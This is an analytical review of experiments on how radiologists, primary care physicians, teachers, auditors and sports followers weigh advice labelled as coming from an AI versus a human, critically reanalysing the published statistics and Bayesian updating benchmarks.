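Radiologists' lower opinion of AI-labelled advice did not reappear in 2023. Gaube and colleagues compared the ratings for the one condition that the experiments shared, right advice without arrows:

| | 2021 (two of eight suggestions wrong) | 2023 (no suggestions wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled advice | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Human-labelled advice | 5.28 | 5.26 |

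The advice in this comparison was correct in both experiments, so better suggestions on these cases cannot explain the higher rating in 2023. The researchers attribute the difference to people forgiving an AI's errors less readily than a human's. Physicians who received two wrong suggestions in 2021 may have rated the AI's other advice lower as a result, but not Dr. Johnson's.

The figures fit this explanation but do not establish it, because physicians were not randomly assigned to an adviser with or without errors. The researchers found no difference between the two samples in attitude to AI or self-reported knowledge of it. The second sample is also unlikely to have been more generous in general, because ratings of the human adviser barely changed. But the 2023 participants had more professional experience, about ten years on average against six. The arrows on half of the cases may also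 have made CHEST-AI seem more capable, which could have raised its ratings even on the cases without them. Two more years of news about medical AI could also have improved physicians' opinion of AI systems without changing how they rated a colleague.

The 2021 data could provide a better test of whether errors damaged the AI's reputation, because each physician saw the cases in random order. If they did, physicians should have rated its correct advice lower after they saw a wrong suggestion than before. The drop should be largest among physicians who rejected the wrong suggestion, since those who accepted it had probably not noticed an error. The researchers published the data files but report only averages across all positions in the sequence.

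### Ratings, confidence and decisions

In the 2021 experiment, the AI label significantly changed only radiologists' ratings of the advice. In the 2023 experiment, it changed how often physicians agreed with the advice but not how they rated it. The difference in ratings in Gaube and colleagues' model was 0.03 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.771), although they write in their abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher.

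The researchers' own figures cast some doubt on one of the explanations they offered in 2021, that the difference in ratings was too small to affect a diagnosis. Radiologists rated wrong advice about 1 point lower than right advice and accepted it about 40 percentage points less often. If acceptance always changed in that proportion to ratings, a label that lowered ratings by half a point would have reduced acceptance by about 20 points. The experiment was large enough to detect a drop of that size in the acceptance of right advice, and it found none.

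More likely, the rating mixes opinions of the findings with opinions of the source. Wrong advice would lower the answers about the findings, while a label could lower the answers about the source without changing what a radiologist sees on the image. The published results don't show whether this happened because the researchers averaged the four answers instead of reporting them separately.

In the 2023 experiment, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as AI-generated (p < 0.0001), while internal and emergency physicians were only 0.06 points more confident (p = 0.497). The simple comparisons behind these p-values seem to count a physician's six answers as if they came from six different people, which overstates the certainty of the results. In the full model, which accounts for repeated answers from the same physician, the label raised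 confidence across both groups by 0.19 points, just short of significance (p = 0.056).

Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists expect an AI to read an X-ray differently from a human, perhaps using information that a human would miss. Agreement from an AI would then be stronger confirmation than agreement from another radiologist. The researchers did not ask physicians whether they believed this, but the data allow a partial check. If the explanation is right, the AI label should raise confidence when the radiologist agrees with the advice, and lower it or leave it unchanged when the radiologist disagrees. Whatever the reason, a rise in confidence without a clear rise in accuracy is a risk, because a confident physician has less reason to look again.

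Other clinical studies find similar gaps between what clinicians report and what they do. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For some prescriptions, the doctors saw an AI's suggested dose, with or without an explanation of which patient data had mattered most. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5. Yet their fluid doses differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 85 ml per hour when they saw the explained suggestion and 90 ml per hour when they saw the suggestion alone. Doctors who thought the explanations useful followed the explained suggestions no more closely than those who did not. In a third condition, doctors saw doses that other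 doctors had chosen, but these differed from the AI's suggestions, so the comparison between human and AI advice does not isolate the effect of a source label.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted them 0.77 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale. Many apparently had some doubt about a recommendation but not enough to reject it.

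Stated trust can sometimes predict reliance, however. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, those who were generally inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the system. They were also more likely to follow its advice when it was right, and to abandon a correct diagnosis when it was wrong. This experiment compared trusting physicians with sceptical ones, whereas Gaube and colleagues compared similar groups of physicians who had read different labels. A survey of trust might therefore help to identify physicians who are likely to rely on a system too much, but it might not predict the effect of changing the label.

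## Expectation: what experts assume about AI advice before they judge it

A physician who reads "AI" above a suggested diagnosis already has beliefs about AI. They may think that AI systems are usually right, tend to raise false alarms, or mostly repeat what is already in the patient's record. These beliefs can affect how much the suggestion changes the physician's mind. The physician may also expect to do better work with an AI's help, and that expectation could change their confidence or performance even if the advice gives them no useful information.

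Researchers can always suppose, after the fact, that people followed AI-labelled advice because they expected it to be good. To test this explanation, they have to measure expectations separately, or tell people how accurate the advice is and compare their reactions with what that accuracy justifies.

### How far advice should move an expert

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, provides the benchmark. With a weight added for the advice, it reads

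log(P / (1 − P)) = log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) + w·log(LR)

P₀ is the probability the expert gives before seeing the advice, and P is the probability they give afterwards. LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as often this advice appears in patients with the disease as in patients without it. A weight w of 1 means the expert updates fully, and a weight below 1 means they underweight the advice. w compares the expert's movement with the movement the evidence justifies, whereas the weight of advice compares it with the distance to the adviser's answer.

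Suppose a test is positive for 80% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 60% of uninfected ones (its specificity). A positive result is then twice as likely in infected patients (80%) as in uninfected ones (40%), so its likelihood ratio is 2. A negative result is a third as likely in infected patients (20%) as in uninfected ones (60%), so its ratio is 1/3. A physician who starts with a 50% probability of infection, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 2 to 1 after a positive result (67%) and to 1 to 3 after a negative one (25%). With a weight of 0.5, the same physician would move only to 59% and 37%.

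Researchers can't tell from the weight why someone discounts the advice. Giving half weight to a ratio of 1/3 leads to the same answer as giving full weight to a ratio of 0.58. A physician who doubts a tool's stated accuracy therefore behaves just like one who accepts the figure but underuses it.

The formula also assumes that the advice contains evidence the physician hasn't yet used. If an AI and a physician both rely on the same symptom, the AI's conclusion partly repeats the physician's own, and the physician should revise their estimate less than the likelihood ratio suggests.

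### Danish physicians and an AI prediction

Huang and colleagues applied this benchmark to 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. Each physician read six descriptions of women aged 22 to 35 with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each woman, the physician estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The physician then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

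One group of 179 physicians saw the prediction of an AI tool that drew on the patient's medical history and a current dipstick test, which detects signs of white blood cells in urine. The other 193 physicians saw the result of the dipstick test itself. The researchers gave both groups the accuracy figures used above, 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and chose at random whether each result was positive or negative. Someone who followed Bayes' rule and took the figures at face value would have reacted the same way to both sources.

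Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.48 percentage points after a dipstick result and by about 11 points after an AI prediction, a difference of 7.63 points. The widely quoted figure of 41% is that difference divided by 18.48. It compares the sizes of the changes, whether the estimates rose or fell.

Physicians who hardly reacted account for much of the difference. Huang and colleagues counted physicians as non-adopters if they moved by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. By this definition, 34.1% of physicians were non-adopters of the AI tool and 6.7% were non-adopters of the dipstick. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues write that non-adopters of the AI tool "largely ignore" it. The word "largely" is needed because physicians who moved slightly also meet the definition.

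The researchers also estimated separate weights for positive and negative results. The table translates them into probabilities for a physician who starts at 50%.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Full updating (weights of 1) | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick (weights of 1.07 and 1.12) | 68% | 23% |
| AI tool (weights of 0.87 and 0.55) | 65% | 35% |
| AI tool, adopters only (weights of 1.26 and 0.77) | 71% | 30% |

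Physicians used the dipstick almost exactly as its accuracy warranted. On average, they treated the AI tool as if its sensitivity and specificity were both about 65%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that non-adopters are mainly responsible for the underuse of the AI tool, because adopters reacted to its positive predictions as strongly as to a positive dipstick. But adopters still gave negative AI predictions less weight than a negative dipstick (0.77 against 1.17), a gap of 0.40 compared with 0.57 for all physicians. The comparison between adopters is also no longer randomised. It covers 93% of the dipstick group but only 66% of the AI group, and the physicians who remain in the AI group may be those who react strongly to any evidence.

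### Why the physicians held back

Before they saw the official figures, physicians on average put the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50%, slightly below the stated values. Among the 94 who had underestimated both, the AI label still reduced movement by 5.5 points, so overrating the dipstick does not seem to explain the label's effect.

After the six cases, the researchers asked physicians to describe in their own words what they had considered when deciding whether to use the result. Adopters of the AI tool more often mentioned its accuracy or the additional data behind it. Non-adopters more often expressed distrust of the tool or of AI in general, or complained that they couldn't see how it reached its result. Adopters also agreed more strongly that the tool used informative data and analysed it well, but didn't claim to understand the tool any better.

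These answers fit the idea that the physicians' prior beliefs determined how much weight they gave the advice. But they answered after making their decisions, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. None mentioned legal liability, probably because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark. Physicians elsewhere may have reasons for caution that this experiment couldn't detect.

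Huang and colleagues found few other differences between adopters and non-adopters. They compared the two groups on 25 characteristics, including age, familiarity with generative AI and quality of prescribing, and only two differed to a statistically significant degree. Adopters' clinics held fewer telephone consultations and used microscopes more often. About one significant difference would be expected by chance in 25 comparisons, so this result at most suggests a link between adoption and a clinic's general use of technology.

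The study also compared the AI tool with a familiar test rather than a person. Physicians had used dipsticks for years but had never seen the AI tool succeed or fail, so the 41% reflects both attitudes to AI and ordinary caution about anything new. A third group, given an equally accurate new laboratory test that involved no AI, would separate the two. The researchers note that they observed a first encounter, and that experience with feedback might reduce the scepticism, or strengthen it if the tool performs poorly.

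### Beliefs about how an AI errs

Experts can have expectations about an AI's typical mistakes as well as its overall accuracy. The dipstick in this experiment misses few infections but raises many false alarms, so a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. Danish physicians learn this as a rule of thumb, and they changed their estimates much more after negative dipstick results than after positive ones. They had the same figures for the AI tool but treated its positive and negative predictions as equally strong. Measured in log-odds, their estimates changed by 0.60 after a positive prediction and 0.61 after a negative one, although the evidence justified changes of 0.69 and 1.10.

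Huang and colleagues infer that physicians had no ready rule for the new tool and didn't work one out from the percentages. A general difficulty with judging the strength of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because it would have affected the dipstick too. Fear of missing an infection is harder to rule out. The researchers argue that this fear would make physicians respond less to a reassuring result than to an alarming one. But physicians who understood that the negative result was stronger, and then discounted it for safety, could also respond equally to both. The discount would have to match the difference in strength by coincidence. Adopters also responded about equally to both results, at a higher level (0.87 and 0.85), which makes the researchers' explanation more likely.

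Discounting negative AI predictions also affected treatment. When physicians had intended to prescribe an antibiotic, they changed their decision in 40% of cases after a negative dipstick and 15 percentage points less often after a negative AI prediction (p = 0.037), though this result comes from only 210 decisions. Across all cases with a negative result, physicians prescribed antibiotics 13.6% of the time after a dipstick and 4.2 percentage points more often after an AI prediction, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). After positive results, prescribing didn't differ significantly between the two sources.

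The experiment can't show which prescriptions were mistakes, because the imaginary patients had no true diagnosis. It also doesn't show that AI predictions generally lead to more antibiotics, and Huang and colleagues limit the finding of increased prescribing to their own setting in their July version. Prescribing rose because this tool was better at ruling infections out than at confirming them, and physicians underused its negative predictions, which were the stronger evidence. If a tool were better at confirming infections, the same habit would lead them to underuse its positive predictions, and they might prescribe too little.

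### Counting the same evidence twice

In the second part of the experiment, each physician assessed three more women, all with mild symptoms. This time they saw an AI prediction and a dipstick result together, and the two always agreed. The researchers told 195 physicians that the AI had not used the dipstick result and 177 that it had. If the AI prediction already makes good use of the dipstick result, seeing that result separately should not change a physician's assessment.

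For physicians who had used the AI tool in the first part, two separate positive results had a combined likelihood ratio of 2.8, while a positive AI prediction that already included the dipstick had a ratio of 2. The separate results would therefore raise a probability of 50% to 74%, and the overlapping ones would raise it to 67%. But physicians changed their estimates by almost the same amount in both cases, on average 21.4 points with separate results and 21.2 with overlapping ones. Economists call this failure to account for overlap correlation neglect.

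It also affected prescribing. Huang and colleagues compared the same physicians' prescribing across cases with the same symptoms and an equally accurate AI tool. The physicians saw a positive prediction first without the dipstick result and later with it. Prescribing roughly doubled from 8.5% when the redundant dipstick result was visible, though growing familiarity with the tool may have contributed because those cases always came later. Over three-quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, but fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI.

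Correlation neglect is also relevant to the 41%. The AI tool used medical records, and the case descriptions included some of the same information, such as whether the patient had diabetes. A physician who noticed this overlap could reasonably have given the prediction less weight than the dipstick. But most physicians didn't adjust for another overlap that the researchers had pointed out, so they probably didn't adjust for this less obvious one.

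Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found both underweighting and double counting in radiologists. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, covers 227 professionals who read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each possible abnormality. Judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, it was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

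The radiologists did use the AI's predictions. Seeing them reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%. But it didn't improve their average accuracy, while seeing the clinical history did. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent made the radiologists more accurate, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

Underweighting alone can't explain this harm, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction and should gain something from it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared several models of how radiologists combine the AI's opinion with their own. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image.

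Wrongly treating AI advice as independent evidence can mislead an expert, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality and that a radiologist, having noticed a faint shadow on an X-ray, puts the probability at 50%. A well-calibrated AI estimates 30% from the same X-ray. If the radiologist treats this estimate as independent, it counts as further evidence of disease because it is well above 10%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would move from 50% to 59%. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so it is probably a reason to move down.

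Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the correct adjustment and the one that assumes independence pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments. In these cases, seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate, as the model predicts. In another 25.1%, where the model predicts a clear benefit, radiologists became more accurate. Accuracy fell slightly in the remaining cases, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out overall.

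Every radiologist in this experiment knew that every prediction came from an AI, so the weight of 0.26 might be what they would give to any outside opinion. The researchers cite other evidence that people underuse new information whatever its origin. A low opinion of the tool is an unlikely explanation, because only 16% of the radiologists said it was inaccurate.

The results suggest that if a label persuaded radiologists to trust the AI more but left the assumption of independence in place, it would increase both the gains from adjusting in the right direction and the losses from adjusting in the wrong one. In the invented case, doubling the weight on the AI would take the radiologist from 59% to 67%, further from the AI's estimate of 30%.

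### The placebo effect of AI

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers in human–computer interaction have tested whether a sham AI can have a similar effect. They tell people that an AI is helping them when none is, so any change must come from the belief.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to solve word puzzles online. In the first experiment, they told a third of the 369 participants that an AI would watch them through their webcam and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. Another third read that the system would adapt to their mistakes, and the rest expected no help. Everyone received puzzles of the same difficulty. Those who believed an AI was helping them expected to do better, but they made about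 as many errors as the others.

In the second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed AI. They rated their performance higher with it, although again their error rates didn't differ significantly. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this may only mean that good puzzle solvers know they are good.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to raise some participants' expectations of an AI and lower others'. They asked 64 people to identify letters flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, half the time with a sham AI that supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress levels. One group read that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the other read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance. Both groups expected to do better with the AI than without it. In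 a second study with 95 people, the negative description again failed to lower expectations.

Participants performed better on average when they believed the AI was active, whichever description they had read. Kloft and colleagues analysed the speed and accuracy of their answers with a model in which people collect evidence until they have enough to decide, and concluded that participants had gathered information faster. If an AI label had this effect on physicians, it would improve their own reading of the case. Accuracy could then rise even when the advice was wrong, whereas more deference can raise accuracy only when the advice is right.

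Newer evidence makes such an effect look doubtful. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested a computer mouse that supposedly had AI support. Participants expected to perform better with it, but their performance did not improve, either as measured or as they rated it themselves. The paper describes effects on objective performance in this field as inconsistent and often absent.

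None of these experiments tested professionals at their own work, and a sham AI that adjusts a puzzle is very different from one that proposes a diagnosis. A closer test would be to give radiologists identical X-rays without any advice, tell half of them that an AI had sharpened the images, and compare the two groups' accuracy.

### Confidence in Olympic forecasts

A label can also raise confidence without clearly changing the judgement. The radiologists in the 2023 X-ray experiment were more confident when correct advice carried the AI label. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, found a similar but much smaller effect among people who follow sport. Shortly before the 2024 Olympic Games, they asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning in men's football, handball and field hockey. They recruited participants mainly through coaches,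 teams and sports mailing lists, and the typical participant rated their own expertise at 7 out of 10.

For some matches, participants also saw a probability attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The researchers had in fact calculated it from betting odds and shifted it up or down, so that the high and low versions were about 15 points apart. Participants who saw the high version gave estimates 4.75 points higher than those who saw the low version. This is an anchoring effect, in which people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen.

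The anchoring effect was 1.32 points larger under the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.156). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 points larger under the expert label to 3.1 points larger under the AI label, so it is very unlikely that these participants had much aversion to AI forecasts. When Wunderlich and colleagues asked which source had helped most, 29% named the expert and 17% the AI. Another 51% said that neither had helped, although they too had moved towards the numbers they saw.

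Participants were about 0.1 points more confident in their estimates under the AI label, on a scale from 1 to 6 (p < 0.001). Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that people may associate an AI with objectivity or statistical precision, but they didn't measure these beliefs. The effect was about as large among participants who rated their expertise highly as among the rest. The increase came almost entirely from field hockey, where the AI label raised confidence by 0.29 points. The label made no significant difference in football or handball, although the task was the same, so its effect on confidence may not carry over even between sports.

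## Perceived competence: when experts let an AI's error stand

An expert who disagrees with a piece of advice has to decide who is more likely to be wrong. General beliefs about AI affect that decision, but so does a narrower judgement about how able this particular source is at this particular task. Suppose that the expert and the source make independent errors, and that exactly one of them is right. If the expert is right with probability p and believes that the source is right with probability s, then

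odds that the source is right = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

An expert who is right 90% of the time and thinks the source is equally accurate should consider each equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the expert thinks the source is right only 80% of the time, the chance that the source is right in a disagreement falls to 31%. At 95%, it rises to 68%. A label that changes the expert's estimate of the source's accuracy can therefore determine whether a disagreement looks like the source's mistake or the expert's own.

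Experts may also consider who is responsible for the decision. A teacher who thinks the first marker takes responsibility for a mark may feel less need to change it, even if it looks wrong. Goulas and colleagues examined perceptions of both ability and responsibility in their experiment with Greek teachers.

### One wrong mark, two possible markers

The researchers recruited 1,339 working teachers through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums. Each teacher first marked a sample exercise, which showed how generous they normally were. They then saw student work in their own subject that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to read that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and to see work that deserved either more or less than 5.

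In the harsh version, the student's answer has five parts, and a list beside it labels four of them correct and one incorrect. The fair mark is therefore 8, but the mark shown is 5. The teacher enters their own mark, and the researchers record its absolute distance from 8, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, and one who enters 7 or 9 has a gap of 1. In the lenient version, only one part is correct, so the fair mark is 2 and the 5 is three points too high.

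Three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist helped write realistic scenarios. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-4o to mark the exercises, and it made similar errors. They deliberately made the fair mark easy to work out, so that a difference between the labels would reflect reluctance to overrule the source rather than difficulty finding the error. A teacher could still suppose that the first marker had some reason for the low mark, such as a serious flaw in the incorrect part, and might be more likely to do so if the marker seemed competent.

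### The results for harsh and lenient marks

| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague label | AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.200 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient mark (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Goulas and colleagues give slightly different figures in the article's text. The averages for harsh marks there are 1.386 and 1.586, and the adjusted difference is 0.302. The published 22% is the adjusted difference divided by the baseline average of 1.386. The raw difference of 0.20 is only about 14% of that baseline.

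The adjusted figure comes from a regression that compares teachers in the same county and subject and controls for characteristics such as age, education and usual generosity. Because the labels were assigned at random, both the raw and adjusted figures estimate the label's effect, and the adjustment mainly removes noise. The raw difference is well inside the confidence interval, which runs from about 8% to 36% of the baseline. The AI label very probably weakened teachers' corrections of the harsh mark, but the effect could plausibly be much smaller or larger than 22%.

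The label also seems to have mattered less than the wrong mark itself. Teachers left on average 46% of the three-point error in place when they believed a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 53% when it carried the AI label. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the suggested 5 caused.

A difference of 0.3 points would arise if one teacher in ten left the 5 unchanged instead of correcting it to 8, or if nearly everyone corrected it by slightly less. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction, but the average distance cannot show which of these happened.

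The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval includes both an increase as large as the one for harsh marks and a decrease twice that size. The result is therefore poor evidence that teachers treat lenient marks from the two sources alike.

Goulas and colleagues report a significant interaction between the label and the direction of the error when they analyse both versions together. A rough calculation from the two adjusted differences, treating them as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.14. The combined model may be more precise, but the evidence that the label's effect depends on the direction of the error is still weaker than the evidence for an effect on harsh marks.

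The trial's public registration also leaves some doubt about how central the comparison was to the original plan. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned two groups of 300 teachers and proposed to measure how close their marks came to the first marker's, but did not mention separate harsh and lenient versions. Averaged over both versions, the adjusted effect on the fairness gap is only about 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

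### More deference or stricter marking?

Teachers seem to have given lower marks under the AI label in both versions. If the label had made them defer more, it would have moved their marks towards the 5, lowering them when the 5 was harsh and raising them when it was lenient. If few teachers went past the fair mark, the average mark for the better work was about 6.6 with the colleague label and 6.4 with the AI label. For the weaker work, the averages were about 3.9 and 3.8.

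Perhaps the AI label simply made teachers mark a little more strictly. If it took 0.2 points off every mark, marks would move 0.2 further from the fair mark of 8 in the harsh version and 0.2 closer to the fair mark of 2 in the lenient one. Both changes fit within the confidence intervals. The apparent asymmetry would then come from measuring distance from fair marks at opposite ends of the scale.

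One possible explanation is that teachers apply the rules more literally after a machine has marked the work, and allow more room for sympathy after a colleague has. A commentary in Silicon Canals points out that teachers generally seem to mark upwards, which would bring them closer to the fair mark when the suggestion is harsh and take them further from it when the suggestion is lenient. Under the colleague label, they ended 1.38 points from the fair mark when the suggestion was harsh and 1.93 points from it when the suggestion was lenient. The AI label may have weakened the tendency to mark upwards.

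An experiment with work that deserved exactly 5 could separate the two explanations. If the AI label increases deference, teachers should give the work about 5 under either label. If the AI label makes teachers stricter, they should give the work less under that label.

### Which teachers were affected

The AI label significantly widened the gap for harsh marks among teachers under 51 (by 0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). Its effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological skills lower. Teaching experience and usual generosity made no significant difference.

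Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The data don't establish this, because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap, and Goulas and colleagues urge caution. They also divided teachers by technological skill at the median, which was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so many teachers in the lower group were probably quite confident too.

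The larger effect among humanities teachers is hard to explain by perceived competence. Goulas and colleagues suggest that an algorithm's advice has more influence where marking criteria are more subjective. But one teacher commented that AI is "fair and accurate in science subjects" and merely helps in the humanities. If teachers generally believe this, perceived competence should make them defer to an AI more in science. This is only one teacher's comment, and the researchers would need to compare ratings of the AI's ability between subjects to find out whether most teachers agree.

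### Lower ratings, weaker corrections

After entering their marks, teachers rated the first marker on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility, each from −5 to +5. They rated the AI lower than the colleague in both versions. In the lenient version, the difference was around 2 points on most scales and largest for responsibility.

They were also reluctant to let AI mark students' work in general. Their willingness averaged −1.03 and their rating of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.33, although 48% used generative AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou called this mismatch between teachers' opinions and their behaviour the most surprising finding.

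Goulas and colleagues tried to explain it with a mediation analysis, which divides the label's effect into a part that passes through a perception (the indirect effect) and a remainder (the direct effect). The indirect effect is the product of two numbers:

indirect effect = (change in the rating caused by the AI label) × (change in the fairness gap for each extra point of the rating)

In the harsh version, the indirect effect was 0.218 through perceived ability and 0.143 through perceived responsibility. The paths through comprehension, fairness and intent were not significant. The researchers conclude that teachers let the AI's harsh mark stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. In the lenient version, all five indirect effects were negative, between −0.138 and −0.302. The researchers argue that in this version a poor opinion of the AI led teachers to correct its mark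 more.

The researchers attribute 73% of the effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to 120% because the researchers analysed each perception separately and the ratings overlap. Both shares are slightly too high because the researchers divided by the main estimate of 0.300, while the direct and indirect effects in each mediation analysis add up to about 0.34. Dividing by that total gives about 64% and 42%.

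### A problem with the signs

A more serious difficulty is that the indirect effect, 0.218, is positive, so the two numbers multiplied to produce it must have the same sign. Goulas and colleagues interpret both as positive, meaning that the AI label raised perceived ability and that higher perceived ability went with a wider gap. Yet they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability *below* the colleague's in both versions. Unless the statistical adjustment reversed that difference, the first number is negative, so the second must be too. In that case, teachers who thought the marker more able would have overruled the marker more and ended closer to 8.

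The published figures allow a rough reconstruction. Ability ratings averaged across both labels were 0.67 in the harsh version and 1.03 in the lenient one. In the lenient version, ratings for the two labels differed by about 2 points. The researchers report that ratings of the AI hardly depended on whether its mark was harsh or lenient.

| Approximate values | Harsh mark | Lenient mark |
|---|---|---|
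| Ability rating, colleague label | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Ability rating, AI label | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Indirect effect through ability | +0.22 | −0.29 |
| Change in the fairness gap per extra rating point | −0.17 | +0.14 |
| Change in the teacher's mark per extra rating point | +0.17 | +0.14 |

In both versions, teachers who rated the marker's ability higher seem to have given the student a higher mark. If seeing the marker as more able had made teachers defer to it, their marks should have moved towards 5, which means lower marks in the harsh version. A simpler explanation is that some teachers score everything generously, so they gave both the marker and the student higher scores. The researchers adjusted for usual generosity but measured it with a single exercise, which would capture only part of it.

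Goulas and colleagues asked for the ratings after teachers had given their marks, so that the questions could not influence the marks. But as Silicon Canals notes, a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to rate its source well, so the ratings may partly be a result of deference. The researchers also randomised the label but not teachers' opinions of the marker. Something else about a teacher could affect both their opinion and their mark, so the researchers describe the analysis as suggestive.

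The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that an AI label can make teachers correct a harsh mark less, but little evidence that perceived competence is the reason. To test this directly, researchers could give every teacher the same AI label and randomly vary the AI's stated record. If perceived competence matters, teachers should leave more of the error in place when they read that the AI usually agrees with experienced examiners. Researchers could test the role of responsibility by varying who is accountable for the final mark. Goulas and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind. In a registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), they plan to test whether contextual and explanatory cues help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

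### Does strictness make a machine seem competent?

According to Megalokonomou, the asymmetry arises because people read strictness in an AI as competence and don't give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt. Goulas and colleagues cite a precedent for this idea, *Brilliant but cruel*, psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1983 study of how people perceive negative evaluators.

The ratings support a slightly different account. Teachers rated a harsh colleague as less able than a lenient one, but their opinion of the AI hardly changed, so the difference in perceived ability between the colleague and the AI was smaller when the mark was harsh.

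Teachers can easily imagine that a colleague marked unfairly because they were tired or disliked the student. A machine can't be tired or dislike anyone, so an odd mark from it may look like the consistent application of some rule. The researchers think the teachers saw algorithms as fixed and rule-based. If this explanation is right, perceived intent should help to account for the label's effect on harsh marks, but the path through perceived intent was small and not significant (0.057, p = 0.149).

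### Auditors who discounted the AI

Auditors reacted in the opposite way to strict advice from an AI. They check whether a company's accounts are fair, and for complicated estimates they often ask a specialist at their firm for a second opinion. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's figures when evidence contradicting those figures came from the firm's AI system instead of a human specialist.

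An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, analyzes data from 170 auditors at the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They reviewed a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the money a bank sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. The audit firm's specialist valued the property securing the loans less optimistically than the bank did, which implied that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some auditors read that the specialist was a group of human valuation experts, and others that it was an AI system called Amadeus. Both groups received the same evidence and the same description of its accuracy and reliability.

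The researchers also varied how the bank had reached its own figure. The bank had either applied detailed market data uniformly or relied on the judgement of its loan officers and analysts. Its managers defended the figure in every case, and the auditors then proposed an adjustment.

| Average proposed adjustment, $ million | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank used a structured method | 19.81 | 11.20 |
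| Bank relied on staff judgement | 22.13 | 19.94 |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors who received the AI's evidence proposed 40% of the full $28 million, compared with 71% for those who received the same evidence from human specialists. When the bank's method looked subjective, the source made no significant difference. The auditors seem to have doubted the AI mainly when the bank had a credible case.

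That last conclusion is less secure than it looks in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who incorrectly answered questions about the source or the bank's method. When they included these people, the interaction between source and method was no longer significant (p = 0.16, even with a one-sided test).

Perceived competence could also explain this result. Auditors were more concerned about the AI's expertise than about the human specialists', though they considered both equally objective. The researchers adjusted for these ratings and still found the interaction. They concluded that auditors were reacting to the source not being human, rather than to doubts about its expertise. But a single question measures those doubts imprecisely, so adjusting for the answers removes only part of the doubts' influence. Like the teachers, the auditors also answered after making their decision.

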